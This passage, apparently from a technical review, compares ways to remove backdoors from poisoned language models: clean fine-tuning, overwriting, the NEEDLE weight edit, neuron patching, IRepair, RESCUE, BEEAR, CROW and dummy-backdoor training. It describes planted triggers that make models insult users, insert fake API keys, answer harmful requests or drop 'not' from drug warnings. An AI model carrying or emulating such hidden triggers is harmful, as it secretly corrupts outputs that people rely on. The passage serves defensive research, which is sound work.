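The 50.9% figure is the right one for comparing this backdoor with those in other studies. The researchers defend the looser count on the grounds that an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer, but the share of faulty outputs matters more for a leaflet that someone translates once and prints.

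The looser count can also hide the benefit of a repair. If every output has the same chance $r$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one hit in 32 is

$$1 - (1 - r)^{32}$$

Suppose a repair cuts $r$ from 50% to 10%. The fault is then a fifth as common, but the chance of at least one hit falls only from nearly 100% to 97%.

The rate $r$ at which outputs contain the command varies between prompts. For the rare string, if every prompt had a rate of 1.8%, 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once, but only 10.5% did. The hits were therefore concentrated on a few prompts, where about one output in six contained the command. A tester with a fixed budget will learn more by trying many different prompts than by generating many outputs for the same few.

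The experiment shows that a strong backdoor can remain after clean training, but not how much of it the training removed. Right after pre-training, only 3.8% of the 4-billion-parameter models' outputs contained the command, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the rate rose to 48.7%. It was 48.3% after preference tuning and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. These changes were small compared with the differences between training runs, which ended with rates from 37% to 62%. The supervised stage ran for about 11,000 updates, more than three times as many as Zhan and colleagues used. Weight decay was zero in both the supervised and preference stages, so the weights didn't undergo even the tiny shrinkage in the toy model.

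With much less poison, the backdoor was weak or absent. In one run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced at least one hit in 32 outputs for 1.4% of prompts. Five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, produced no hits. The earliest published rates for those five runs were measured after supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether clean training removed the backdoor or the models never learned it.

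### Experiments where clean training worked

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all the poisoned examples at the start, which taught it to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present, and then continued with harmless data. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The same number of clean examples had made little difference when they were mixed in with the poisoned ones. In a mixture, each poisoned example can restore the effect that the clean ones have just weakened, which can't happen when all the poisoned examples come first.

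The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia weakened more slowly. They continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100%, but how fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread through the training batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates, so an early measurement may not predict the final result.

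In a related Pythia run, the model was trained on five batches of only poisoned data near the end of its original training. During the clean training that followed, its ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates. The weight $u$ in the toy model slows down in the same way, though this may be a coincidence. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, so the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger. This could make the fault harder to find, because a tester who tried a similar phrase would no longer see it.

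A small amount of clean data worked when it directly opposed the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. With 100 such examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The researchers suspect that the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor was easier to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights.

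This approach may not work when the attack makes the model omit a word, such as "not" in "Do not take". A model that should always answer in English can learn to avoid German everywhere without making new errors. But "take" is often the right word after "Do", as in "Do take with food", so training the model to always avoid it there would create errors. Adding more examples of "Do not take" avoids that problem, but the model already predicts them well, so it would learn little from them.

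Further training on clean data worked less well in other experiments. In the one by Wen and colleagues, the attack success rate was still about 40% afterward. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a large gap between clean and triggered performance remained after up to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, although that experiment used a model that finds documents rather than one that writes text.

### Choosing the clean data and the length of training

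Clean training is most likely to work when the trusted data happens to contain the trigger with correct outputs. This is technically overwriting, even if the defender doesn't know it is happening. How often the trigger appears in the trusted data depends on how common it is. In 100,000 examples from a relevant source, a drug name that occurs once per 1,000 examples would appear about 100 times, while one that occurs once per 100,000 would appear about once. A general collection of conversations might not contain either name.

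To repair a translation model that drops "not" from drug leaflets, the defender should train it on leaflets about as many different drugs as possible, with plenty of sentences that contain a negation. The leaflets should also vary in length and style, because either can be a trigger. If the backdoor activates on any input above a certain length, training on any correctly translated leaflet above that length helps weaken it.

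The form of the poisoned documents may matter for the same reason. The 92.7% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* came from ordinary prose that described the pairing, while poisoned documents written as sample conversations gave a rate of only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern learned from other conversations, but may not correct something the model has learned as a fact. However, the conversational version had a rate of zero before fine-tuning too, so the models may have learned it less well.

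A weakly learned backdoor is easier to remove. If the trigger adds 5 to the score of "take" instead of 7, the combined score needs to fall by only 0.4 rather than 2.4 before "not" becomes the more likely token again. Clean training can also appear to succeed too early. Just after "not" becomes more likely, "take" still has a probability of almost one half, so the defender should check that probability as well as the output.

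The number of updates needed to remove a backdoor varies. About 3,000 removed most of the backdoor in the software-repair models, but after about 11,000, one still worked in half of the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs. A higher learning rate changes the weights faster, but it can damage other abilities, as can longer training. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples, its score on a set of easy multiple-choice science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the model had trained on free-form answers and often didn't reply with the letter of its chosen answer. The researchers expected that better-chosen harmless data would prevent the loss.

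## Repair when the trigger or failing inputs are known

Clean fine-tuning is unreliable because training on ordinary examples may never affect the weights that the trigger acts through. A defender who knows the trigger can write training examples that do affect them, or can work out what the trigger changes inside the model and edit the weights directly. In the main comparison of the two approaches, editing removed a planted line of code that further training left almost untouched, but training worked better against simpler backdoors. A defender who has only some failing inputs can still attempt a repair, though the methods for this were developed to fix ordinary errors.

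### Overwriting

In overwriting, the defender deliberately trains the model on triggered inputs with correct outputs. For a translation model that drops "not" whenever a leaflet names a certain drug, this takes four steps:

1. Collect varied inputs. The leaflets should differ in length, style and subject, and many should contain the kind of sentence that goes wrong.
2. Insert the trigger the way it occurs in real use. Here that means replacing the drug named in each leaflet with the drug that sets off the fault, in different positions in the sentence.
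3. Pair each input with a correct output. The model can often supply this itself if the defender translates the leaflet with its original drug name and then changes the name in the translation. If the trigger is length, the defender can translate the text in short pieces and join them. A topic or a style usually calls for a human translator or a trusted model.
4. Mix in ordinary examples without the trigger.

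The toy model from the previous section shows why the fourth step matters. In that model, the trigger adds $v = 7$ to an ordinary score of $u = -4.6$ for "take". On a triggered example where "not" is correct, the loss has the same derivative with respect to $u$ and $v$, so plain gradient descent lowers both equally. To bring the probability of "take" back to 0.01 on triggered inputs, the total score must fall by 7, which leaves $v$ at 3.5 and $u$ at -8.1.

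The trigger then still has half its effect, and the model has become biased against "take" everywhere. On ordinary inputs, the word's probability is 0.0003 instead of 0.01, so the model may write "Do not take with food" when the leaflet says "Do take with food". Including ordinary examples corrects this, because if "take" is the right word in 1% of the examples both with and without the trigger, the loss is lowest at $u = -4.6$ and $v = 0$. The triggered examples should therefore also include some sentences where "take" correctly follows "Do".

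### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE (Kim et al., October 2026) calculates a change to the weights instead of training the model. The defender needs the weights, the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but doesn't need a reference model or poisoned examples.

For each token, a model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Kim and colleagues ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the vectors over the tokens of the responses. At each layer this gives a mean $\mu_t$ for triggered prompts and $\mu_o$ for ordinary ones. The difference $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$ is the average shift that the trigger causes. They removed the part of $\delta$ that lies along $\mu_o$ and scaled the rest to length 1:

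$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^\top \delta}{\lVert \mu_o \rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert \tilde b \rVert}$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention step and one at the end of its MLP, the part that processes each token separately. If $W$ is one of these matrices, the basic edit is

$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W)$$

A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Let $\mu_o = (4, -3)$ and $\mu_t = (7, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which is already perpendicular to $\mu_o$ and has length 5, so $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. Take

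$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b^\top W = (2,\ 3), \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix maps the input $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, which has a component of 2 along $b$. The new matrix maps it to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $b$. This is true of the new matrix's output for every input, because $b^\top W' = 0$.

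The basic edit has a side effect. In the models that Kim and colleagues tested, $b$ overlapped with directions that make the model refuse harmful requests, so removing it also weakened refusal. They therefore estimated four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and compliant answers to harmful requests, and made these directions the columns of a matrix $R$. The edit then uses only the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

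$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

In the example, suppose there is one refusal direction, $(1, 0)$. Then $u = (0, 0.8)$, and the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1.5 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row, which determines the matrix's output along the refusal direction, hasn't changed, and $b^\top W'$ is still zero. But the edit is larger, since the square root of the sum of the squared changes is 4.5, compared with 3.6 for the basic edit. The ratio of the two sizes is $1/\lVert u \rVert$, so it grows as $b$ gets closer to the refusal directions. If $b$ lay entirely within them, $u$ would be zero and no such edit would exist.

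NEEDLE applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so after each layer NEEDLE fits a small correction that brings the refusal components back towards their old values.

Kim and colleagues tested the constraint on one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B. The basic edit cut the ASR from 100% to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced that rise to 11.6 points, and full NEEDLE reduced it to 5.8 points, with an ASR of 3%. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and raised harmful answers by only about 2 points, but benchmark scores fell by 4.05% instead of 0.21%.

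### Six attacks on two models

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, one for every pairing of three target behaviours with two triggers. The behaviours were replying "You are stupid!", refusing a harmless request with a fixed sentence, and inserting a fake API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service) into code the model wrote. The triggers were a made-up word somewhere in the prompt and a line at the start stating the year.

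NEEDLE was compared with four repairs that train the model further. Clean fine-tuning used 100 general instructions with good answers, and overwriting used the same 100 examples with the trigger inserted. CROW adds a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX finds suspicious parts of the model by comparing clean copies with deliberately backdoored ones.

The table gives averages over the six attacks, with standard deviations for the ASR. Capability loss is the relative fall in benchmark scores, so a negative number is an improvement. The next column is the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The last column is the KL divergence per token on ordinary prompts, $\sum_v p(v) \ln\big(p(v)/p'(v)\big)$. It measures how far the repair moved the next-token probabilities from $p$ to $p'$.

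| Model and repair | ASR | False trigger rate | Capability loss | Harmful answers | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no repair | 99.50% ± 0.71 | 1.25% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.67% ± 2.41 | 1.00% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.25% ± 41.56 | 0.75% | -0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, overwriting | 29.42% ± 41.31 | 0.25% | -0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.00% ± 8.77 | 0.25% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
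| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.58% ± 34.64 | 0.50% | -1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, no repair | 99.08% ± 0.84 | 1.92% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.00% ± 6.16 | 1.17% | 0.72% | -3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.42% ± 45.10 | 0.75% | -2.00% | -2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, overwriting | 29.58% ± 41.15 | 0.42% | -1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.25% ± 41.02 | 0.50% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.75% ± 28.66 | 0.25% | -3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

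NEEDLE has the lowest mean ASR on both models and changes ordinary outputs the least. But with a standard deviation of 41 points around a mean of 29%, the mean is probably not close to the ASR of any single attack. The table below gives the results for each attack. Each cell lists the ASR for the made-up word, then for the line with the year.

| Target behaviour | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Overwriting | CROW | BD-VAX |
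|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 3% / 0.5% | 22.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | 15% / 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal | 0% / 6.5% | 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 24.5% / 1.5% | 96.5% / 71.5% |
| Gemma, API key | 0% / 0% | 98% / 95% | 84% / 91.5% | 2.5% / 0% | 29.5% / 12.5% |
| Qwen, insult | 2% / 1% | 3.5% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 10.5% / 0.5% | 2% / 0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 11.5% / 15.5% | 92% / 99.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 92.5% / 93.5% | 54.5% / 3% |
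| Qwen, API key | 0% / 0% | 98.5% / 99% | 85.5% / 90% | 95.5% / 87% | 74% / 33% |

Overwriting either worked almost perfectly or hardly worked. Its average ASR over the eight insult and refusal tests was 0.4%, against 5.0% for NEEDLE, so NEEDLE has the better overall mean only because of the API key tests. The refusal tests also give the clearest evidence that putting the trigger into the training data helps. With the same 100 examples and settings, clean fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 92%, while overwriting reduced it to 0.5%.

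Some of the answers still counted as hits after NEEDLE's repair were unrelated to the trigger, because the scoring rule counted any answer that contained certain words, such as "stupid". For Gemma's insult backdoor with the made-up trigger word, 3% of answers matched after the repair, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Qwen's refusal backdoor partly survived, with matches in 11.5% and 15.5% of answers to prompts with the trigger and at most 1.5% of answers to prompts without it. Kim and colleagues expected refusal to be the hardest case, because NEEDLE protects refusals and the backdoor's target behaviour is itself a refusal.

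Overwriting increased harmful answers in the refusal tests by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Qwen's average improvement of 3.74 points with NEEDLE comes from one insult test, where harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. Over the other five tests, they rose by about 1.2 points on average.

A low KL divergence isn't always good, because it measures the distance from the backdoored model, which may have other problems. The two Gemma models with the insult backdoor answered 48% and 64% of harmful requests harmfully, while the two with the API key backdoor did so about 23% of the time. The insult training probably weakened refusal in general. The insult models' shares were 53% and 67% after NEEDLE, and 39% and 42% after clean fine-tuning. A defender who also wants to undo the poisoned data's other effects may need to train the model further after the edit.

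Most of these backdoors were planted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. NEEDLE also worked when Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor by training every weight, reducing the ASR to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. The ASR was 0.5% on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a removed backdoor returns after later fine-tuning.

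### The inserted API key

The API key attack is the closest of these to a token-level fault because it adds one line to otherwise normal code. NEEDLE removed it in all four tests, and none of the 200 triggered coding answers per test contained a key. After overwriting, 84% to 91.5% of the answers still contained one.

The most likely explanation is that the overwriting data contained few or no requests for code. This is an inference, since Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the test with different repair data. But they had trained this backdoor to appear only when the prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code. The poisoned model already answered other triggered prompts normally, so there was almost nothing for overwriting on general prompts to correct.

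In the toy model, let $c$ be 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be $u + vsc$ instead of $u + vs$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is then $psc$. This is zero for a prompt that doesn't ask for code, even when the trigger is present, just as the derivative was zero for every clean example with the original score.

The shift in the model's next-token probabilities also supports this explanation. On triggered coding prompts, overwriting changed these probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.07, while NEEDLE changed them by 0.75 to 0.85. In Gemma's insult tests, where overwriting worked, it changed them by 3.6 and 5.5 on triggered prompts.

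The comparison was also uneven. Kim and colleagues gave both methods the same knowledge of the trigger, but they estimated NEEDLE's direction for this attack from coding prompts. A fair test would give the overwriting method triggered coding requests with clean code as answers.

Missing code examples can't be the only explanation, because CROW trained on the same 100 general instructions and almost removed the key from the two Gemma models' answers. But it used a learning rate five times as high, and the models' scores on an instruction-following benchmark fell from over 70% to below 40%. On Qwen, CROW left the key in at least 87% of answers.

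To repair a model that leaves out the word "not", the defender should overwrite using examples that combine the trigger with the circumstances in which the fault occurs. If the model drops the word only from warnings about one drug, overwriting on sentences that name the drug but give no warning, such as descriptions of its tablets, will achieve very little.

### What NEEDLE would need to restore a missing "not"

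Nobody has tested NEEDLE on a fault this small, and its averaging would probably have to change. If the trigger affects only one of 25 output tokens, averaging over the whole output shrinks the difference to a twenty-fifth of its size at that token. The defender could instead compare the activations at the token "Do" alone, using the same partial translation for both versions of a leaflet, as in a paired test.

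For the refusal attacks, Kim and colleagues similarly ran the same normal answer after the triggered and untriggered prompts. Directions taken from a single position worked poorly against the insult backdoor. With the direction from the first generated token, the basic edit left an attack success rate of 78.5% on Gemma and 26.5% on Qwen. They conclude that the insult backdoor acts across the whole response. A missing "not" depends much more on one position, so this result may not apply to it.

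If the trigger is a real drug name, the repair could make the model confuse that drug with others. When Kim and colleagues converted their directions into the vocabulary tokens they correspond to, they found pieces of the made-up trigger word, along with "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult attack and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the API key. The model doesn't need a made-up word, but removing the corresponding directions for a real drug could remove whatever distinguishes it from other drugs. A defender could try to prevent this by adding to $R$ directions that separate the drug from similar ones, because the formula protects any directions in $R$ as long as part of $b$ lies outside them.

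### Neuron patching

Sometimes the defender has failing leaflets and their correct translations but doesn't know what the leaflets have in common. The simplest repair is to fine-tune on those pairs, which amounts to overwriting if the leaflets contain the trigger. With only a few pairs, the model may memorise them and still fail on other leaflets. Other methods change only a small part of the model to try to limit the damage, though the experiments below all dealt with ordinary errors rather than backdoors.

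An early example is neuron patching, which Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, applied to models that write code. It fixes one wrong token at a time. A neuron in an MLP adds its own vector $r$ to the residual stream when it is active. The method scores the neurons by how much they contributed to the wrong token, then tries a patch on each of the ten highest-scoring ones:

$$r' = \frac{r + \alpha s}{1 + \alpha}$$

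Here $s$ is a vector that points from the wrong token towards the right one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the patch. The method applies the most effective patches first and stops when the right token becomes the most likely. If five patches aren't enough, it restores the old weights.

Patching one neuron was usually enough to fix an error. For CodeLlama-7B, the exact-match score rose from 0.773 to 0.885 on single lines of Python and from 0.580 to 0.809 on shell commands. But Gu and colleagues measured these scores on the same examples they had used to patch the model, so the gains don't show that the patches fixed similar errors elsewhere.

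To fix a dropped "not", this method needs the position of the fault and the right token. The defender can get both by aligning the faulty translation with a correct one. The patched neuron may also be active on other inputs, where it would push the model towards "not" and could turn "Do take with food" into "Do not take with food". The defender would have to test each patch on leaflets without the fault and prefer neurons that are active mainly on the failing leaflets. As with clean fine-tuning, the defender should also check the remaining probability of "take".

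### IRepair

Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, let the faulty outputs determine which layer to train. For each batch, the method computes the loss on the bad outputs and measures the length of its gradient in every layer:

$$S_\ell = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L_{\text{bad}} \rVert$$

The method then trains only the layer with the largest value, using the correct outputs for the same inputs. The chosen layer can change from batch to batch. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

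In a test on toxic text from three models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, this repair lowered the average toxicity score from 43.6 to 4.9 out of 100 and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 17.1 to 19.0. A common preference-tuning method that trains all the weights lowered the toxicity score to 16.7 and raised perplexity to 20.6.

Choosing one layer in advance gave an average toxicity of 28.0. It worked about as well as IRepair on the one model where a single layer clearly stood out, but had almost no effect on the other two. Imtiaz and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated IRepair only on toxicity.

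A toxic answer is often bad throughout, but a translation with a missing "not" is almost entirely correct, so IRepair's gradient would mostly reflect the correct words. The faulty word might contribute very little, because a strong backdoor makes the model confident in it. If "take" has a probability of 0.92, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is only -0.08, compared with -0.5 for a correct word with a probability of 0.5. A defender could get a clearer signal by computing the gradient only at the position of the fault, with "not" as the correct token. If "not" has a probability of 0.08, the derivative with respect to its logit is -0.92.

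### RESCUE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, which appeared in September, look for individual rows of the MLP matrices. Their method has four stages:

1. Freeze the weights and search for rows that the model can do without. Switching them off should make the corrected answers to failed questions more likely while keeping the model's good answers to other questions.
2. Let the model write several answers with those rows off, score the answers, and adjust the choice of rows by reinforcement learning.
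3. Switch rows back on in small groups, as long as the errors stay fixed.
4. Switch the remaining rows on again and train only those on the corrected answers.

On a mixed set of school mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had mostly failed, switching off 1.40% of the rows raised accuracy from 6% to 69%, and training those rows raised it to 75.5%. The set included the examples used for the repair. On the wider benchmark, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but LoRA fine-tuning on the same errors lowered it to 50%. On medical questions, accuracy rose from 0% to 81% on the repair set but stayed at 59% on the benchmark.

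A set of problems that fail in the same way is a better comparison with a backdoor than mixed errors, which have many causes. Liu and colleagues built five such sets for each model. For Qwen3-8B, switching off less than 0.5% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–4% to 76–94%. For four of the ten sets, they also ran the same optimisation starting from an equal number of random rows, which gave average accuracies of at most 13.5%.

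The repairs depended heavily on wording, at least for Qwen. When Liu and colleagues rephrased the problems and switched off the same rows, Qwen's accuracy was only 16% to 42%. Llama's was higher, at 53% to 94%. A repair built from leaflets that all phrase a warning as "Do not take with alcohol" could therefore miss "Alcohol must not be combined with this medicine".

To repair a dropped "not", RESCUE would need failing sentences with varied wording, their correct translations, and a set of inputs the model already handles well. That set should include sentences where "take" correctly follows "Do". It would also need an automatic score that checks whether a translation keeps the negation and accepts "unsafe" as well as "not safe".

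The second stage learns only from differences between answers to the same input. If the model drops "not" 92% of the time and eight translations are sampled per input, all eight will contain the fault for about half of the inputs. In those cases, RESCUE relies more on the corrected translation. With 32 samples per input, all would contain the fault for only about 7% of inputs, but the repair would take about four times as much text generation.

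## Repair when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has neither the trigger nor any failing inputs can't write the examples needed to overwrite the backdoor, and clean training alone is unreliable. Repairs therefore depend on a guess about what backdoors have in common. One guess is that a trigger disturbs the model's internal activity in a way the defender can imitate. Others are that removing one backdoor weakens the rest, or that different backdoors use the same few parts of the network. So far, repairs based on these guesses have worked best when the defender knew what kind of error to expect.

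### Training against simulated triggers

BEEAR, a method from 2024, replaces the missing trigger with a change to the model's activations. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, describe how it alternates between two steps. First it searches for a vector $\delta$ that makes the model begin a bad answer when added to the activations of one layer. For harmful requests, the search aims for the opening word "Sure". Then it trains the weights to give a safe answer even with $\delta$ added. In outline:

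$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{bad}}(x, \delta; \theta)\big], \qquad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{good}}(x, \delta^*; \theta)\big]$$

$L_{\text{bad}}$ is the loss on the unwanted output and $L_{\text{good}}$ is the loss on the correct one. If the real trigger shifts the activations in roughly the direction of $\delta^*$, a model that has learned to resist $\delta^*$ should also resist the real trigger.

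CROW needs no target output. It assumes that a trigger makes the model's activations change abruptly from one layer to the next, which *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) gives as the observation behind the method. CROW therefore trains on clean data with a penalty on such changes. In simplified form, with $h_\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $N$ for the number of layer pairs, the loss is

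$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\big(1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})\big)$$

It also perturbs the input embeddings slightly during training, so that the activations stay smooth under disturbances that might resemble a trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues compared both methods with their own on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests. Each table cell gives the ASR, then a general helpfulness score out of 10. The method in the last row is explained below.

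| Repair | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.30 | 92.9% / 5.21 | 77.8% / 5.04 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% / 5.40 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 24.2% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8% / 5.16 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 76.8% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.59 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 16.2% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% / 5.44 | 7.1% / 5.42 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

BEEAR's best result came with a helpfulness score of 1.59, so the repaired model was hardly usable. A model that refused every request would also have had a low ASR in this test. CROW had almost no effect in this test. In the NEEDLE comparison, it nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but left an average ASR of 63% on Qwen. In a third comparison, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that CROW lowered the average ASR from 65% to 45%. All three comparisons come from researchers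 with a rival method, who may not have tuned CROW as carefully as their own. Even so, a defender who can't measure the result shouldn't assume that CROW has worked.

To use BEEAR against a dropped "not", the defender would have to guess this fault and search for a vector that makes "take" likely after "Do". Clean models probably have such vectors too, because their activations must differ between "Do take with food" and "Do not take with alcohol". Training against the wrong vector might only make the model write "not" more often. CROW doesn't require this guess, but a trigger that affects only one word may not cause an abrupt change for the penalty to smooth out.

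### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In the method in the last row of the table, the defender first trains the suspect model to misbehave on a trigger of the defender's own choosing, called a dummy trigger. The defender then overwrites that backdoor by training the model to respond correctly to the dummy trigger. If the attacker's unknown backdoor works through the same parts of the model, the second step should weaken it too.

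Iwahana and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how a trigger shifts the activations. For a trigger $t$, a rule $g$ that puts it into a prompt, and a set of prompts $D$, the average shift at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Pairs of triggers that both made the model answer harmful requests shifted its activations in similar directions. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity between the shifts was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an inserted word and a style. Similar answers might produce similar activations without any shared mechanism, so a further test included an adversarial suffix, which gets harmful answers without relying on a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the shifts from the two backdoor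 triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the suffix.

The repair needs little data or computing time. The first step trained the model on 200 examples with the dummy trigger and harmful answers, plus 200 refusals to keep its safety training intact. The second step used 200 examples with the dummy trigger and refusals. Together, the steps took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Across three models and three types of unknown trigger, the final ASR was at most 7.1%. Llama and Qwen stayed about as helpful as before, while Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1.

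It's less clear how much the planting contributes, because Iwahana and colleagues don't report a run that trained the model on refusals with the dummy trigger without planting it first. In the Llama model whose backdoor trigger was an inserted string, the model answered 33% of harmful requests containing the dummy word even before the planting, compared with 5% without any trigger. Some of the repair may therefore be ordinary overwriting, using a word that already partly works like the real trigger.

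The method also failed when the two backdoors had different target behaviours. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it lowered the ASR of the harmful-answer backdoor only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and had no effect on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task. A simpler explanation is also possible. The insult examples used harmless prompts, so the second step may never have trained the model on harmful requests, the only ones on which the unknown backdoor acted. This would resemble the failure of overwriting on the API key attack.

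The most relevant experiment for token-level faults is on school mathematics. The backdoor made the model give a different wrong answer to each problem. After the repair, Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without a trigger. The behaviour shared by the dummy and unknown backdoors therefore doesn't have to be a fixed phrase or a refusal. A defender who has heard that a model sometimes loses negations, but has no leaflet in which this happened, could use a dummy backdoor that drops negations from the same kind of text. Nobody has tried this. The defender would need to know the type of fault, though not the trigger, and would have to check afterwards that the dummy backdoor was gone.

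### Defensive triggers paired with random words

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tried to avoid guessing the fault. Their defender controls instruction tuning and suspects the data. Before training, the defender adds four short made-up triggers to the data. Each appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with a nonsense string of ordinary words. Kim and Lee hope the model will learn one general association between strange inputs and strange responses that also covers the attacker's trigger.

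A second stage then breaks the habit with only 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to read. Let $x$ be a clean instruction, $y$ its correct answer, $x_d$ the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ the nonsense. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

CE is the ordinary training loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability than the nonsense, even when the trigger is present. As printed, this term uses the plain ratio, so its gradient almost vanishes when the nonsense is much more likely than the correct answer, which is when the repair most needs a strong gradient. A reimplementation can avoid this problem by using the logarithm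 of the ratio, as preference tuning usually does.

In these experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data, or about 10,000 examples, to make the model abusive or unhelpful. On Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the two stages reduced the attack success rate to at most 3.7%, from initial rates of 36% to 96%. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples often left it above 80%. But the repaired versions of Qwen3-8B followed ordinary instructions less reliably than a version trained on unpoisoned data. They succeeded on 77% to 89% of the 218 test instructions, compared with 90% for the unpoisoned version.

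Kim and Lee tested whether the triggers had merged by measuring how much of the activation shift from one kind of trigger lay within the two main directions of the other. The average was 25% for the abusive backdoors and 37% for the refusals, compared with less than about 0.1% for random directions. The overlap was far from complete, although the repair worked almost completely.

The number of defensive triggers mattered a great deal. The table gives the ASR for abusive answers on Qwen3-1.7B.

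| Defensive triggers | Inserted token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
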